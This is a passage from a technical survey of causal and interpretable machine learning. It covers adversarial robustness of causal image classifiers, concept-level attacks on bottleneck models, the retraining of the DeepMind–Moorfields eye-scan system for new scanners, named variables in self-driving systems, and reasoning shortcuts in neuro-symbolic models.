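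The proof recovers the agent's causal model from its choices. In the disease example, suppose someone tells the agent how often the rash agrees with the diagnosis at each new hospital. A perfect agent follows the rash when that rate is above 80% and the exposure when it is below. An observer who knows nothing about the chemical can lower the rate step by step, notice where the agent switches, and infer that exposure agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time. The observer can also give healthy people a rash and see that the agent, once told of this, ignores the rash, which shows that the rash is not a cause. With enough such experiments, the observer can reconstruct the whole causal graph and its probabilities.

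The theorem is compatible with the results on the sixteen tasks. It applies to agents that withstand a very wide range of shifts, and a model can do well on one mild shift without having learned any causal structure. An agent that has learned that the rash is a symptom can also still use it wherever it is informative.

Binkyte and colleagues cite the theorem as support for causal methods and describe the causal models it concerns as implicit. The theorem establishes that an observer could recover the causal model from the agent's behaviour, but it places no condition on how the agent stores that model. No unit inside the agent has to represent exposure or the rash. This matters for the design of safe systems because an end-to-end network that met the theorem's conditions could have its causal knowledge spread over millions of weights, where no engineer could read or correct a single variable.

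## Four causal image classifiers under adversarial attack

An attacker chooses shifts to fool a model, which nobody had done in the sixteen table tasks. A classifier that bases its answer only on an image's content should still be hard to fool.

In *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Models*, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) tested four image classifiers built on this idea. The models that separated content and style more lost less accuracy under attack. But one weak model accounts for much of that pattern, and the two models with the best average accuracy under attack had been trained on attacked images.

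### Why an attack might work through style

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) traces adversarial examples to spurious correlations between style and label. In its causal graph, content causes both the image and its label, while style causes only the image. Style and label are independent in the world but become linked once the image is known. Suppose a brown patch in a photograph could be a dog's coat or dry grass. Learning that the ground is dry grass makes a dog less likely, even if dogs are equally common on every kind of ground. A network can learn many such links in training, and an attacker can exploit them without changing the dog.

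People still see a dog in the altered picture, which suggests that its content has hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which networks trained on mislabelled images still classified ordinary images well. Those networks must have used features that people do not notice.

But a network may also use the content and measure it badly. For example, a few altered pixels could shift a network's estimate of where a runway corner is, even though the corner is content. That people are not fooled shows only that they measure the content more reliably. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives superposition as a rival explanation in its title. Superposition is the overlap between features that Lu and colleagues measured in language models.

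### The back-door adjustment

Most causal networks try to approximate a formula from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, the back-door adjustment. If s is the spurious, or confounding, signal in an image X, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σₛ P(Y | X, s) · P(s).

An ordinary prediction weights each s by P(s | X), its probability given the image, while the adjustment uses P(s), how common it is overall. Suppose s is the background, an animal's shape is ambiguous, and a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.3 on snow. If half of all photographs show grass and half show snow, the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 on either background. An attacker who makes the network misclassify snow as grass moves the ordinary prediction from 0.3 to 0.9, but the adjusted one stays at 0.6. The adjustment does not protect against an attacker who distorts the network's estimate of the animal's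 shape.

Image models can only approximate the sum, because the possible backgrounds, camera angles and kinds of light are endless and the models use a small sample of them. They also have to separate s from the content first, usually without labels for s.

The formula is valid only if s covers the common causes of the image and the label. In the CausalAdv graph, the common cause is the content. Changing the pixels by hand would not change which animal stood in front of the camera, so P(Y | do(X)) would be P(Y), the same for every image. For these models, the sum is therefore better understood as averaging out the influence of style.

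### The models and the test

Two of the four models use adversarial training, which fits the network to the most damaging altered version of each training image that an attack can find:

minimize over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all changes δ of size at most ε.

The models separate content from style in different ways:

- CAMA, which Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) introduced in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, works from labels to images. For each possible label, it estimates how probable the image would be, allowing for natural variation such as handwriting and for manipulations such as shifting the picture sideways. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable label.
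- CaaM, from *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021), multiplies the image's features by a mask to get the causal signal and by the opposite mask to get the spurious one. It groups training images with similar spurious signals and averages over the groups. Its designers tested it on objects in unusual settings, which is a different problem from attacks.
- CausalAdv extracts the two signals with projections at right angles to each other, and adds random noise to the style signal to represent other styles. It uses adversarial training.
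- DICE blanks out the pixels that matter most to a reference classifier and treats what is left as spurious. It averages over a stored set of these leftovers, 20 in this study, and also uses adversarial training.

Ness and colleagues trained each model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE all used the same basic network, ResNet-18. The researchers then used three standard attack algorithms, in seven settings, to make small changes to the test images, with full access to each model's weights.

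To measure separation, the researchers took every pair of test images i and j and calculated the distance Aᵢⱼ between their causal signals and the distance Bᵢⱼ between their spurious signals. After centring both sets of distances on zero, the distance correlation DC follows from

DC² = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²).

The separation score is 1 − DC. Unlike an ordinary correlation, DC is zero only when the two signals are independent.

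| Dataset and model | Separation | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CAMA | 0.916 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 13.8 |
| MNIST, CaaM | 0.016 | 99.6% | 18.3% | 81.3 |
| MNIST, CausalAdv | 0.715 | 99.3% | 97.4% | 1.9 |
| MNIST, DICE | 0.743 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CAMA | 0.930 | 35.1% | 23.3% | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CaaM | 0.064 | 83.6% | 4.5% | 79.1 |
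| CIFAR-10, CausalAdv | 0.845 | 80.5% | 45.4% | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DICE | 0.332 | 79.3% | 39.7% | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CAMA | 0.905 | 15.2% | 9.2% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CaaM | 0.315 | 54.7% | 1.7% | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CausalAdv | 0.896 | 52.4% | 23.7% | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DICE | 0.196 | 52.1% | 22.3% | 29.8 |

### What the correlation of 0.820 refers to

The abstract reports a correlation of 0.820 between separation and adversarial robustness. In the detailed results, the correlation is −0.820 and is between separation and the percentage points of accuracy lost. The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack is only 0.429, which is not statistically significant.

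Measuring the loss in percentage points favors CAMA, which lost only 6 points on CIFAR-100 because its accuracy was only 15.2% before the attack. CausalAdv lost 28.7 points but was still right more than twice as often as CAMA under attack. Measuring the loss as a share of the original accuracy is fairer to strong models, and the correlation is then −0.720. But, as with the hospital deaths, a model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score. CAMA's low accuracy may be partly due to the test, because Ness and colleagues used a version of CAMA designed for a two-class task to classify both sets of photographs.

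The twelve results come from only four models, so they are not independent. Averaging each model over the three datasets gives a correlation of −0.89, but with only four points the p-value is 0.11. Without CaaM, the correlation across the other nine results weakens to −0.48, with a p-value of about 0.19. CaaM also had no training against attacks, which is a simpler explanation for its collapse than poor separation.

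CausalAdv and DICE make a better comparison, because both had that training and used the same basic network. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv had a separation score of 0.896 and DICE had 0.196, yet their accuracy under attack differed by only 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.845 and 0.332, and accuracy differed by 5.7 points. Separation may help, but the differences in accuracy are small, and the two models differ in other ways. Ness and colleagues found that as DICE trained on CIFAR-100, its separation kept rising after its accuracy under attack had started to fall.

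CAMA on MNIST is the best evidence for the causal approach. Without adversarial training, it was accurate on unaltered digits and 81.8% accurate under attack. But CAMA is the only one of the four classifiers that works from labels to images, so its robustness may come from that rather than from separation.

One weakness of the separation score is that swapping the causal and spurious signals would not change it. A spurious signal of pure noise would also score almost perfectly, and CausalAdv's spurious signal is close to noise. Its average distance correlation with the image was only 0.128, and a network used to reconstruct the image from it did less than 1% better than one given no information.

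### Standard attacks and adapted ones

A defence can look strong because the attack was unsuited to it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a well-known checklist for avoiding this: use several kinds of attack, adapt them to the defence, and confirm that running them longer makes no difference. Ness and colleagues attacked every model with the same seven settings from a software library and adapted none of them.

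CAMA's accuracy in particular might be lower under a better attack, because CAMA draws random samples each time it classifies an image, and this randomness can keep an attack from finding the most damaging changes. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CAMA, acknowledge that their causal assumptions exclude attacks calculated from the model's own gradients, and all seven settings used attacks of that type.

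Zhang and colleagues did test CausalAdv against an adapted attack that took the model's style term into account. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.68% under this attack and 51.82% under the standard one. Running the standard attack for longer reduced accuracy to 48.05%, so the 51.82% figure was somewhat too high.

### How much the causal part adds

Ness and colleagues did not include an ordinary network, with or without adversarial training, so their results cannot show what causal structure adds. The CausalAdv experiments allow that comparison, because removing the style term from the model's objective leaves ordinary adversarial training. They cover two common forms of adversarial training, Madry and TRADES, tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

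| Training method | Without the style term | With the style term |
|---|---|---|
| Madry | 49.58% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 52.46% | 54.09% |

The style term adds about 2 points, and another variant of adversarial training with no causal component reached 53.74%. In a smaller network with Madry training, the style term raised accuracy under a simpler attack from 51.92% to 54.44% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83.56% to 80.42%.

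Adversarial training has since improved by much more than 2 points. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, whose accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10 range from 43.21% to 70.69%. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), all the competitive models on that leaderboard rely on adversarial training.

Supporters of causal and generative classifiers object that adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence built around a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The defence first cleans the altered image, then infers the causes of the label and predicts from those alone. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 86.39% across several attacks not used in its training, about 4 points more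 than the next best defence. This figure is not comparable with the leaderboard figures because it averages over different kinds of attack.

The same paper includes a small experiment on artificial data that isolates the effect of separating content from style. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 0% under a fairly weak attack. Under a much stronger attack, a causal model that mixed content and style was 61.4% accurate, and one that separated them was at least 71.8% accurate. Separation helped, but modelling how the data arose helped far more. However, the researchers generated the data from the causal graph that their model assumes.

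Later papers on diffusion models make more cautious claims about robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a thorough re-evaluation found the models' robustness gains overestimated, and that their randomness makes them difficult to test. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), small classifiers that used the features of an existing diffusion model gained some robustness with little extra computation, but were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both altered and unaltered images.

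Another option is to add causal ideas to adversarial training. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images in each class of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy fell for many classes and rose for some. Their earlier method had subtracted all of the background's influence, including useful evidence. The new method estimates whether the background helps in each image, and it outperformed comparable adversarial training on both altered and unaltered images. Its advantage comes from keeping some non-causal evidence that a strict causal design would exclude.

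### Attacks on the concepts

A concept bottleneck model can give the right label under attack and still report the wrong concepts. This matters if a doctor reads the bone spur score as well as the overall grade. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for small image changes that altered the concepts but not the label. In jointly trained models, these changes removed 66% of the targeted bird attributes and substantially changed 62% of the knee findings. With sequential training, the figures were 56% and 54%. A conventional attack that ignored the concepts changed 1% or fewer, so an ordinary robustness test would have missed the problem.

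This is partly because a linear formula that turns ten findings into one grade leaves nine independent directions in which the findings can change without changing the grade. An attacker can raise the bone spur score and lower another finding's score to compensate.

Sinha and colleagues then trained the models on images altered to cause concept errors. In the best version, the attack succeeded on only 23% of the bird attributes and 1% of the knee findings. Making the concepts more robust therefore took adversarial training, as it did for labels.

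By contrast, Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that bottleneck models resisted weak and moderate attacks better than end-to-end networks. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that Rasheed's team measured the robustness of the final label, while Sinha's team measured that of the concepts. Zhang and Hu's team compared a bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier on generated bird images, which they could alter by disturbing the generator's internal code or by switching named concepts before it produced the image. Under deliberate attack, the bottleneck model was more robust than the ordinary classifier to changes in the code but less robust to changes in the concepts.

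The bottleneck had no clear advantage under random changes. On the bird images, its predictions changed more often than the ordinary classifier's at every strength tested, although only one of the differences was statistically significant. A longer list of concepts did not reliably help. On a simpler dataset with 27 concepts, the largest random changes altered 9.29% of the bottleneck's predictions and 9.42% of the ordinary classifier's. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%. These results cover only generated images and bottlenecks added to already trained networks, so a model trained with its concepts from the start might behave differently.

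The output layer affects how much a wrong concept reduces accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) randomly corrupted up to half of the predicted concepts. Accuracy fell less when the model compared the whole list of concepts with a typical list for each class than when it added up weighted scores. In a weighted sum, a single wrong concept with a large weight can change the predicted class.

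## Repairing one stage of an eye-scan system when the scanner changes

Correcting a bone spur score by hand fixes only one patient's prediction. A lasting repair has to change the model, ideally only the part at fault. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a repair to a two-stage system for reading eye scans, built by the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. On another manufacturer's scanner, the system's error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.6%. After the team retrained only the first stage, it fell to 3.4%.

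### From scan to tissue map to referral

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. Clinics use it to decide how soon a patient needs to see a specialist. The pictures vary because scanners differ in contrast, noise and resolution, and because the same disease looks different in different patients. De Fauw and colleagues used a separate network to handle each kind of variation.

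A segmentation network labels every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) with one of 15 classes. Twelve are parts of the eye or signs of disease, such as fluid inside the retina, and three are faults in the image, such as those caused by a blink. The resulting map of labels is the only input to a classification network, which outputs one of four referral decisions (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only) and estimates the probability of each of ten diagnoses.

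To train the segmentation network, ophthalmologists outlined the tissues in 877 scans. They marked only about three of the 128 slices in each, which took as much work as outlining 21 scans completely. The classification network learned from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, with labels based on clinical records and a review of the scans. Training was sequential, because the classification network learned from maps that the segmentation network had produced from these scans. It could therefore have learned to rely on peculiarities of those maps.

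The map is a much wider bottleneck than a list of bird attributes. The classification network receives about 4.5 million voxels, which can record the shape, position and thickness of every labelled tissue. But each voxel has one definite label, so the map cannot leak information through small differences in scores, the way the wing scores of 0.10 and 0.20 did.

### Accuracy on the original scanner

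The researchers tested the system on 997 new patients, using later clinical records to establish the right referral. The system's referral was wrong for 5.5% of them. Eight experts judged the same scans, and the best two, both retina specialists, were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time. The other six did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them did about as well as the system. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

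The researchers also trained an end-to-end version of the classification network on the raw scans with the same 14,884 referral labels, and its error rate was also 5.5%. The tissue map therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it required the 877 outlined scans, which the end-to-end network did not need.

### Several maps for an ambiguous scan

In some parts of a scan, nobody can tell from the image which tissue is present. The researchers therefore trained five segmentation networks on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different image order. Each network produces a tissue map of the scan, and five classification networks each make a prediction from each map. The final prediction is the average of these 25 predictions. The maps agree where the image is clear but often differ where it is ambiguous, so clinicians can compare them to see which regions are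 in doubt.

The maps can also help explain a mistake. One 84-year-old man had advanced degeneration of the retina and needed only a routine referral. The system recognized the degeneration but recommended an urgent referral because it also flagged possible new blood vessels growing under the retina. The map showed material beneath the retina that suggested earlier vessel growth, so a clinician could see what the system might have misread.

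Agreement between the maps is weaker evidence that they are right, because all five networks learned from the same outlines and may make the same mistake. Fog could similarly shift the estimates of all four runway corners at once.

### A new scanner

The original scanner was a Topcon 3D OCT-2000. De Fauw and colleagues chose the Heidelberg Spectralis as the new scanner, partly because its images look so different. They have higher contrast, and each scan has 49 slices instead of 128. The segmentation network labelled some of the unfamiliar structures as extra layers of retina, and its five versions produced very different maps. An engineer who didn't know the right referral for any patient could therefore still see that this first stage had failed.

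The researchers outlined tissues in 527 slices from 152 Heidelberg scans and retrained the segmentation network on these and the original 877 scans. They left the classification network unchanged. They also ran a smaller trial with a Zeiss scanner.

| New scanner | Newly outlined training scans | Wrong referrals before | Wrong referrals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 152 | 54 of 116 (46.6%) | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |
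| Zeiss Cirrus | 6 | 10 of 61 (16.4%) | 6 of 61 (9.8%) |

The improvement on the Heidelberg scans is far too large to be chance. The final error rate is less certain, because four mistakes in 116 patients are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. Five retina specialists, who also had photographs and notes, made between two and four mistakes on the same patients. The Zeiss result is weak evidence because the difference is only four patients.

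The repair took more work than the figure of 152 scans suggests. The researchers used another 112 labelled Heidelberg scans, for a total of 264, to choose the network's design and settings. The repair needed no new referral labels for training, but it may have used some for these design choices, because the researchers' list of datasets gives referral decisions for the 112 scans. They also added a separate set of input layers to the segmentation network for each scanner.

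### Why the repair worked

If d is the scanner, x the scan, m the tissue map and y the referral, the system assumes that

p(y | x, d) = p(y | m) · p(m | x, d),

with a sum over possible maps, as in the runway example. The scanner appears only in the second factor. A patient with fluid under the retina needs the same referral whichever machine took the picture, so a new machine changes how tissue looks but not what should happen next. This is a good example of a sparse mechanism shift.

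The repair also requires the map to mean the same thing on both scanners. The ophthalmologists ensured this by outlining the same classes on both, and the software resampled the Heidelberg maps to the size that the classification network expected. That network was trained on the old segmentation network's maps but worked well with the new one's, so it probably relied more on the tissues than on peculiarities of the old network's maps. This somewhat supports the exclusion claim.

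Outlines also provide far more information per scan than referral decisions. At the network's resolution, 527 slices contain about 121 million labelled pixels. Most of these labels can be predicted from neighbouring pixels. Even so, a choice between four referrals provides at most two bits per scan, or 304 bits for all 152 scans.

### The missing comparison with an end-to-end network

De Fauw and colleagues reported the end-to-end network's accuracy only on the original scanner, so their results show that retraining one stage works, but not that it works better than retraining a whole network.

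A fair comparison would give both designs the same amount of expert time. Outlining tissue is slow, and a hospital might be able to collect referral decisions for many more scans in the time it takes to outline 152. The comparison should also include an end-to-end network that learns to predict the outlines as an extra task, as in the bird and knee experiments. If that network adapted equally well, the benefit would come from the outlines and not from the two-stage structure. The test would also need more patients, because reliably distinguishing an error rate of 3.4% from one twice as high takes about 650 per model, or fewer if both models read the same scans.

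An end-to-end network can sometimes adapt without any new labels. Tu, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained networks to detect abnormal development of the fovea, the centre of the retina. A network trained on one scanner classified 95% of normal retinas from another as abnormal. To repair this, the researchers added a second classifier that tries to identify the scanner from the network's internal features. Training minimizes

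L_c − λ · L_d,

where L_c is the error in the diagnosis, L_d is the error in identifying the scanner, and λ sets the balance between them. The features therefore have to be useful for diagnosis and useless for recognizing the machine. With labelled scans from the old device and only unlabelled ones from the new, the false-positive rate fell from 95% to 11%.

Tu and colleagues then tested six adapted networks on 242 scans from a Heidelberg device, which had supplied none of their training scans. Four ranked an abnormal scan above a normal one at least 95% of the time. The other two, whose labelled scans came from a Topcon device, did so 87% and 79% of the time.

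This weakens the argument that a system needs named variables to be easy to repair. Tu and colleagues' task was easier than De Fauw's, with one yes-or-no answer instead of a choice among four referral decisions, so the error rates are not comparable. The tissue map still makes a repair easier to check. An ophthalmologist can look at a few maps and see whether the layers are in the right place, while Tu and colleagues needed diagnosed scans to find that two of their networks had transferred less well.

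### Foundation models and new scanners

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on many unlabelled images and then adapt to particular tasks. RETFound, the best known for the retina, was trained on about 1.6 million OCT images and photographs. Such broad training might make a network less sensitive to the choice of scanner.

*OCTCube-M* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 26,605 three-dimensional scans from Heidelberg devices. The model predicted disease from Topcon and Zeiss scans more accurately than RETFound, even though RETFound had learned from Topcon images. But the scanner seems to have changed before the final training on labelled examples. If so, the result shows that general features carry over to a new machine, but doesn't show that a finished diagnostic system would stay accurate after the change. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language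 foundation models in ophthalmology* also reports that several models stayed accurate on outside datasets.

A larger network alone does not seem to solve the problem. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that general-purpose networks with fewer than 30 million parameters had the best balance of accuracy and size on every task. RETFound, which has 303 million parameters, had an advantage only on the hardest task, grading diabetic eye disease. Many studies still use a single type of scanner, which *Fine Tuning RETFound with Clinically Guided Foveal ROI for Automated DRIL Classification* names as a limitation of its own work. *FOCUS* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether foundation models for retinal photographs perform well on unfamiliar datasets.

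A change of scanner does not always make a model less accurate. Jeffry Hogg of Moorfields told The Ophthalmologist that a model can pick up subtle differences between devices, but that this had not reduced accuracy in his team's study of Topcon and Heidelberg images. For segmentation, however, *AA-OCTSeg* (2026) treats differences between devices as one of the main difficulties.

Foundation models can also draw the tissue map. *MIRAGE* (2025) compares segmentation networks by their Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions and is 100 for a perfect match. On familiar OCT data, the foundation model scored 78 to 80 and four specialist networks scored 74 to 79. On a different dataset, the foundation model scored 91 and the specialist networks scored 47 to 61. The two datasets probably differ in difficulty, so scores are comparable only within each dataset. Using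 a foundation model in the first stage might therefore reduce the need for repairs while keeping a map that clinicians can inspect.

### What the tissue map cannot carry

Each voxel in De Fauw's map has one label, so the map can't record two properties of the same spot or a continuous quantity such as the degree of inflammation. It also groups most of the retina's layers into a single class. The thickness of the nerve fibre layer, which matters in glaucoma, is therefore missing, and retraining the classification network would not recover it.

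Networks that read the raw scan can use details that De Fauw's map leaves out. Liu and colleagues tested their model on eight eye diseases, and its largest gain over RETFound was on glaucoma. The model also predicted diabetes, in one case from scans that showed hard exudates, small deposits that can be an early sign of diabetic eye disease. De Fauw's map has no class for these deposits.

De Fauw and colleagues suggest allowing several labels per voxel or adding channels for continuous features. *The Predictive Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence-Based OCT Analysis for Age-Related Macular Degeneration* describes a different approach in a later Moorfields system. To predict which patients would develop a severe form of macular degeneration within six months, Yim and colleagues combined a tissue-map model with a second model that takes the raw scan as input. The second model is in effect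 a side channel that can use what the map omits, but retraining the segmentation network would not adapt it to a new scanner.

Some of the omitted information may be unreliable anyway. *Artificial intelligence in stroke risk assessment and management via retinal imaging* reports that RETFound's score for predicting stroke from OCT images fell from 0.75 to 0.56 (0.5 is chance) in an outside group of patients. The review lists overfitting and shortcuts as suspected causes.

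### The system outside the hospital

*Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a later field test of the Moorfields system on scans from British optometry practices. The system could process images from only 204 of 396 participants. According to the team's longer report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), the system supported two manufacturers' devices, and 30% of the images from those devices had an unsuitable size or format. The device-independent map could not help with these images because the software could not read the files.

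Where the system worked, it correctly identified 96% of the patients who needed a referral but only 20% of those who did not. For urgent referrals, the figures were 74% and 90%. The 20% is imprecise, with a plausible range of 8% to 37%, because few participants needed no referral. Sharma and colleagues think the errors probably arose because the system followed fixed referral rules, while clinicians also considered patients' history and preferences. Every referral the system recommended was correct under its own rules.

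If the rules are the problem, engineers could keep the segmentation network and change only the step from tissue map to referral. This would be the opposite of the repair for the Heidelberg scanner, and the trial did not test it.

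## Named road variables and end-to-end control in driving

The eye-scan system put a readable map between the picture and the decision. Engineers of self-driving cars disagree about whether to put something similar between the camera and the steering wheel. Research on driving has also shown that a model can follow correct traffic rules and choose the right action on every training image while its named variables mean the wrong things, a fault that the earlier cases did not expose.

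### Pipelines, networks and the middle way

A pipeline first works out where the vehicles, lanes and signals are, then plans a path from that description. An end-to-end network maps the camera image directly to steering and braking. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) called the first design mediated perception and the second behavior reflex, and proposed a third, direct perception. Their network computes a few indicators that matter for driving, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a simple controller uses them to drive.

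DeepDriving trained a network on 12 hours of human driving in a video game, and the network drove well in varied virtual environments. The paper also trained a network to estimate the distance to other cars in KITTI, a dataset of real road images. The KITTI result bears on whether a network can recover named variables from real images, but the driving was tested only in the game.

Chen and colleagues described their indicators as compact yet complete. Completeness is hard to achieve on a public road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes beside it are clear. The road would seem drivable from a short list of distances, but a sensible driver would turn around or take another route.

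Getting labels was another obstacle. In *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Uwabeza Vianney and Cao (2019) obtained them cheaply by pairing Google Street View panoramas with road attributes from OpenStreetMap. They noted that most autonomous vehicles at the time used mediated perception and relied heavily on detailed 3D maps.

### What the companies say

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, once used separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" and argues that nobody can maintain it at scale. The company now prefers a few large models that learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

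This is also much of the case for end-to-end driving. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies describe these networks as capable of humanlike reasoning. If they are right, newer companies could reach the road without repeating Waymo's 15 years of work.

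Waymo does not go that far. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Neither the interview nor Waymo's two posts gives the test results behind this claim. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start.

Waymo's design is a hybrid. Its components pass each other learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, and error signals travel back through the whole system during training. The system also produces a compact description of the objects in the scene, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses it to check planned paths while driving, run simulations and evaluate the car's behaviour. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*,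 reported that the company published these details after several deadly incidents involving pets.

The embeddings are a side channel, in the terminology of research on concept models. A planned path can depend on anything they contain, so the exclusion claim does not apply to this design. The named objects are mainly for checking the plan.

Language models have made another kind of hybrid possible. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) describes a driving model that writes out named quantities along with its path. In one example, the car is travelling at 4.3 metres per second and the text gives a red light 11.6 metres ahead, less than the 12.9 metres needed. The planned path covers 10.57 metres in five seconds, so the car should stop about a metre before the light, which agrees with the final distance of 1.1 metres given in the text. Comparing the path with the text can reveal a plan that contradicts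 its own explanation, but not an error in the stated distance to the light, for example if the light is really 8 metres away.

### What a readable layer adds and loses

With named variables, engineers can test perception separately from planning. They can count how often the system misses a pedestrian without waiting for a miss to produce a dangerous plan. They can also write a rule that rejects any path through an occupied space, which is difficult if no variable represents which spaces are occupied.

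However, errors can accumulate along a pipeline. If five stages each handle 99% of scenes correctly, and a mistake at any stage spoils the plan, the pipeline handles about 95% of scenes correctly. End-to-end training reduces this problem because later stages can learn to compensate for the usual mistakes of earlier ones.

The interface also discards information. Suppose a detector gives a shape at the kerb a 40% chance of being a pedestrian. If the interface passes on only objects above 50%, the planner receives no sign of a pedestrian and has no reason to slow down. Passing on the probability would fix this case, but it would not help with a police officer's hand signals if nobody had thought to include them in the interface.

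Waymo's hybrid avoids much of this loss and still allows each proposed path to be checked. A separate validation layer compares the paths with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. In Kletz's terms this is active protection, like the water spray, because the hazard remains and the layer has to work each time.

How much such a guard helps depends on whether it fails independently of the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 trips and the guard misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million trips. But if half of the dangerous paths come from a missed pedestrian, and the guard misses the same pedestrian because it relies on the same perception, one gets through about every 20,000 trips. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but its 2025 post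 describes a single decoder that generates both the paths and the signals for validating them, so some errors could affect both.

### Right actions from wrong concepts

All these checks assume that the variable called "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians. Researchers have studied how this assumption fails in neuro-symbolic models, in which a network predicts concepts and logical rules, usually written by people, turn them into an answer. Developers often train these models only on final answers because labelling concepts is expensive.

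*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analysed the resulting fault, called a reasoning shortcut, in which the model gives accurate answers using concepts with unintended meanings. Unlike leakage, where a concept score carries extra information, a reasoning shortcut can occur even if each concept is a plain yes or no.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain it with a simplified driving task. The rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If the model treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping is

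1 − (1 − 0.9) · (1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

Training rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. If the model predicts a red light and no pedestrian when the image shows a pedestrian crossing on a green light, it has both concepts wrong but receives almost no penalty, because "stop" is still the correct action.

A network could therefore learn to swap the two concepts, classifying every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, and the car would still stop whenever it should. The swap becomes dangerous when the rules change, as in a second task where an ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians.

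| What is in the road | Ordinary car, either reading | Ambulance, correct reading | Ambulance, swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

With the swapped reading, the ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives toward a pedestrian. The rules are correct in both tasks, and no test on ordinary cars would have revealed the problem.

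The swap also defeats two of the main uses of named variables, which are explaining what the car does and proving that it behaves safely. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation given is a red light. An engineer could prove mathematically that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but that variable now represents red lights, so the proof would not cover pedestrians.

### The formal condition

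Let g be the true concepts in an image and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an action. Let α describe what the network has learned, so that α(g) is the set of concepts it reports when the true ones are g. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for at least one of them.

The number of possible shortcuts is the number of maps α that satisfy the first part, minus one for the correct map. The simplified task has four combinations of pedestrian and red light. Only "neither" means go, so the network has to identify it correctly. The other three all mean stop, so the network can map each of them to any of the three. That gives 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

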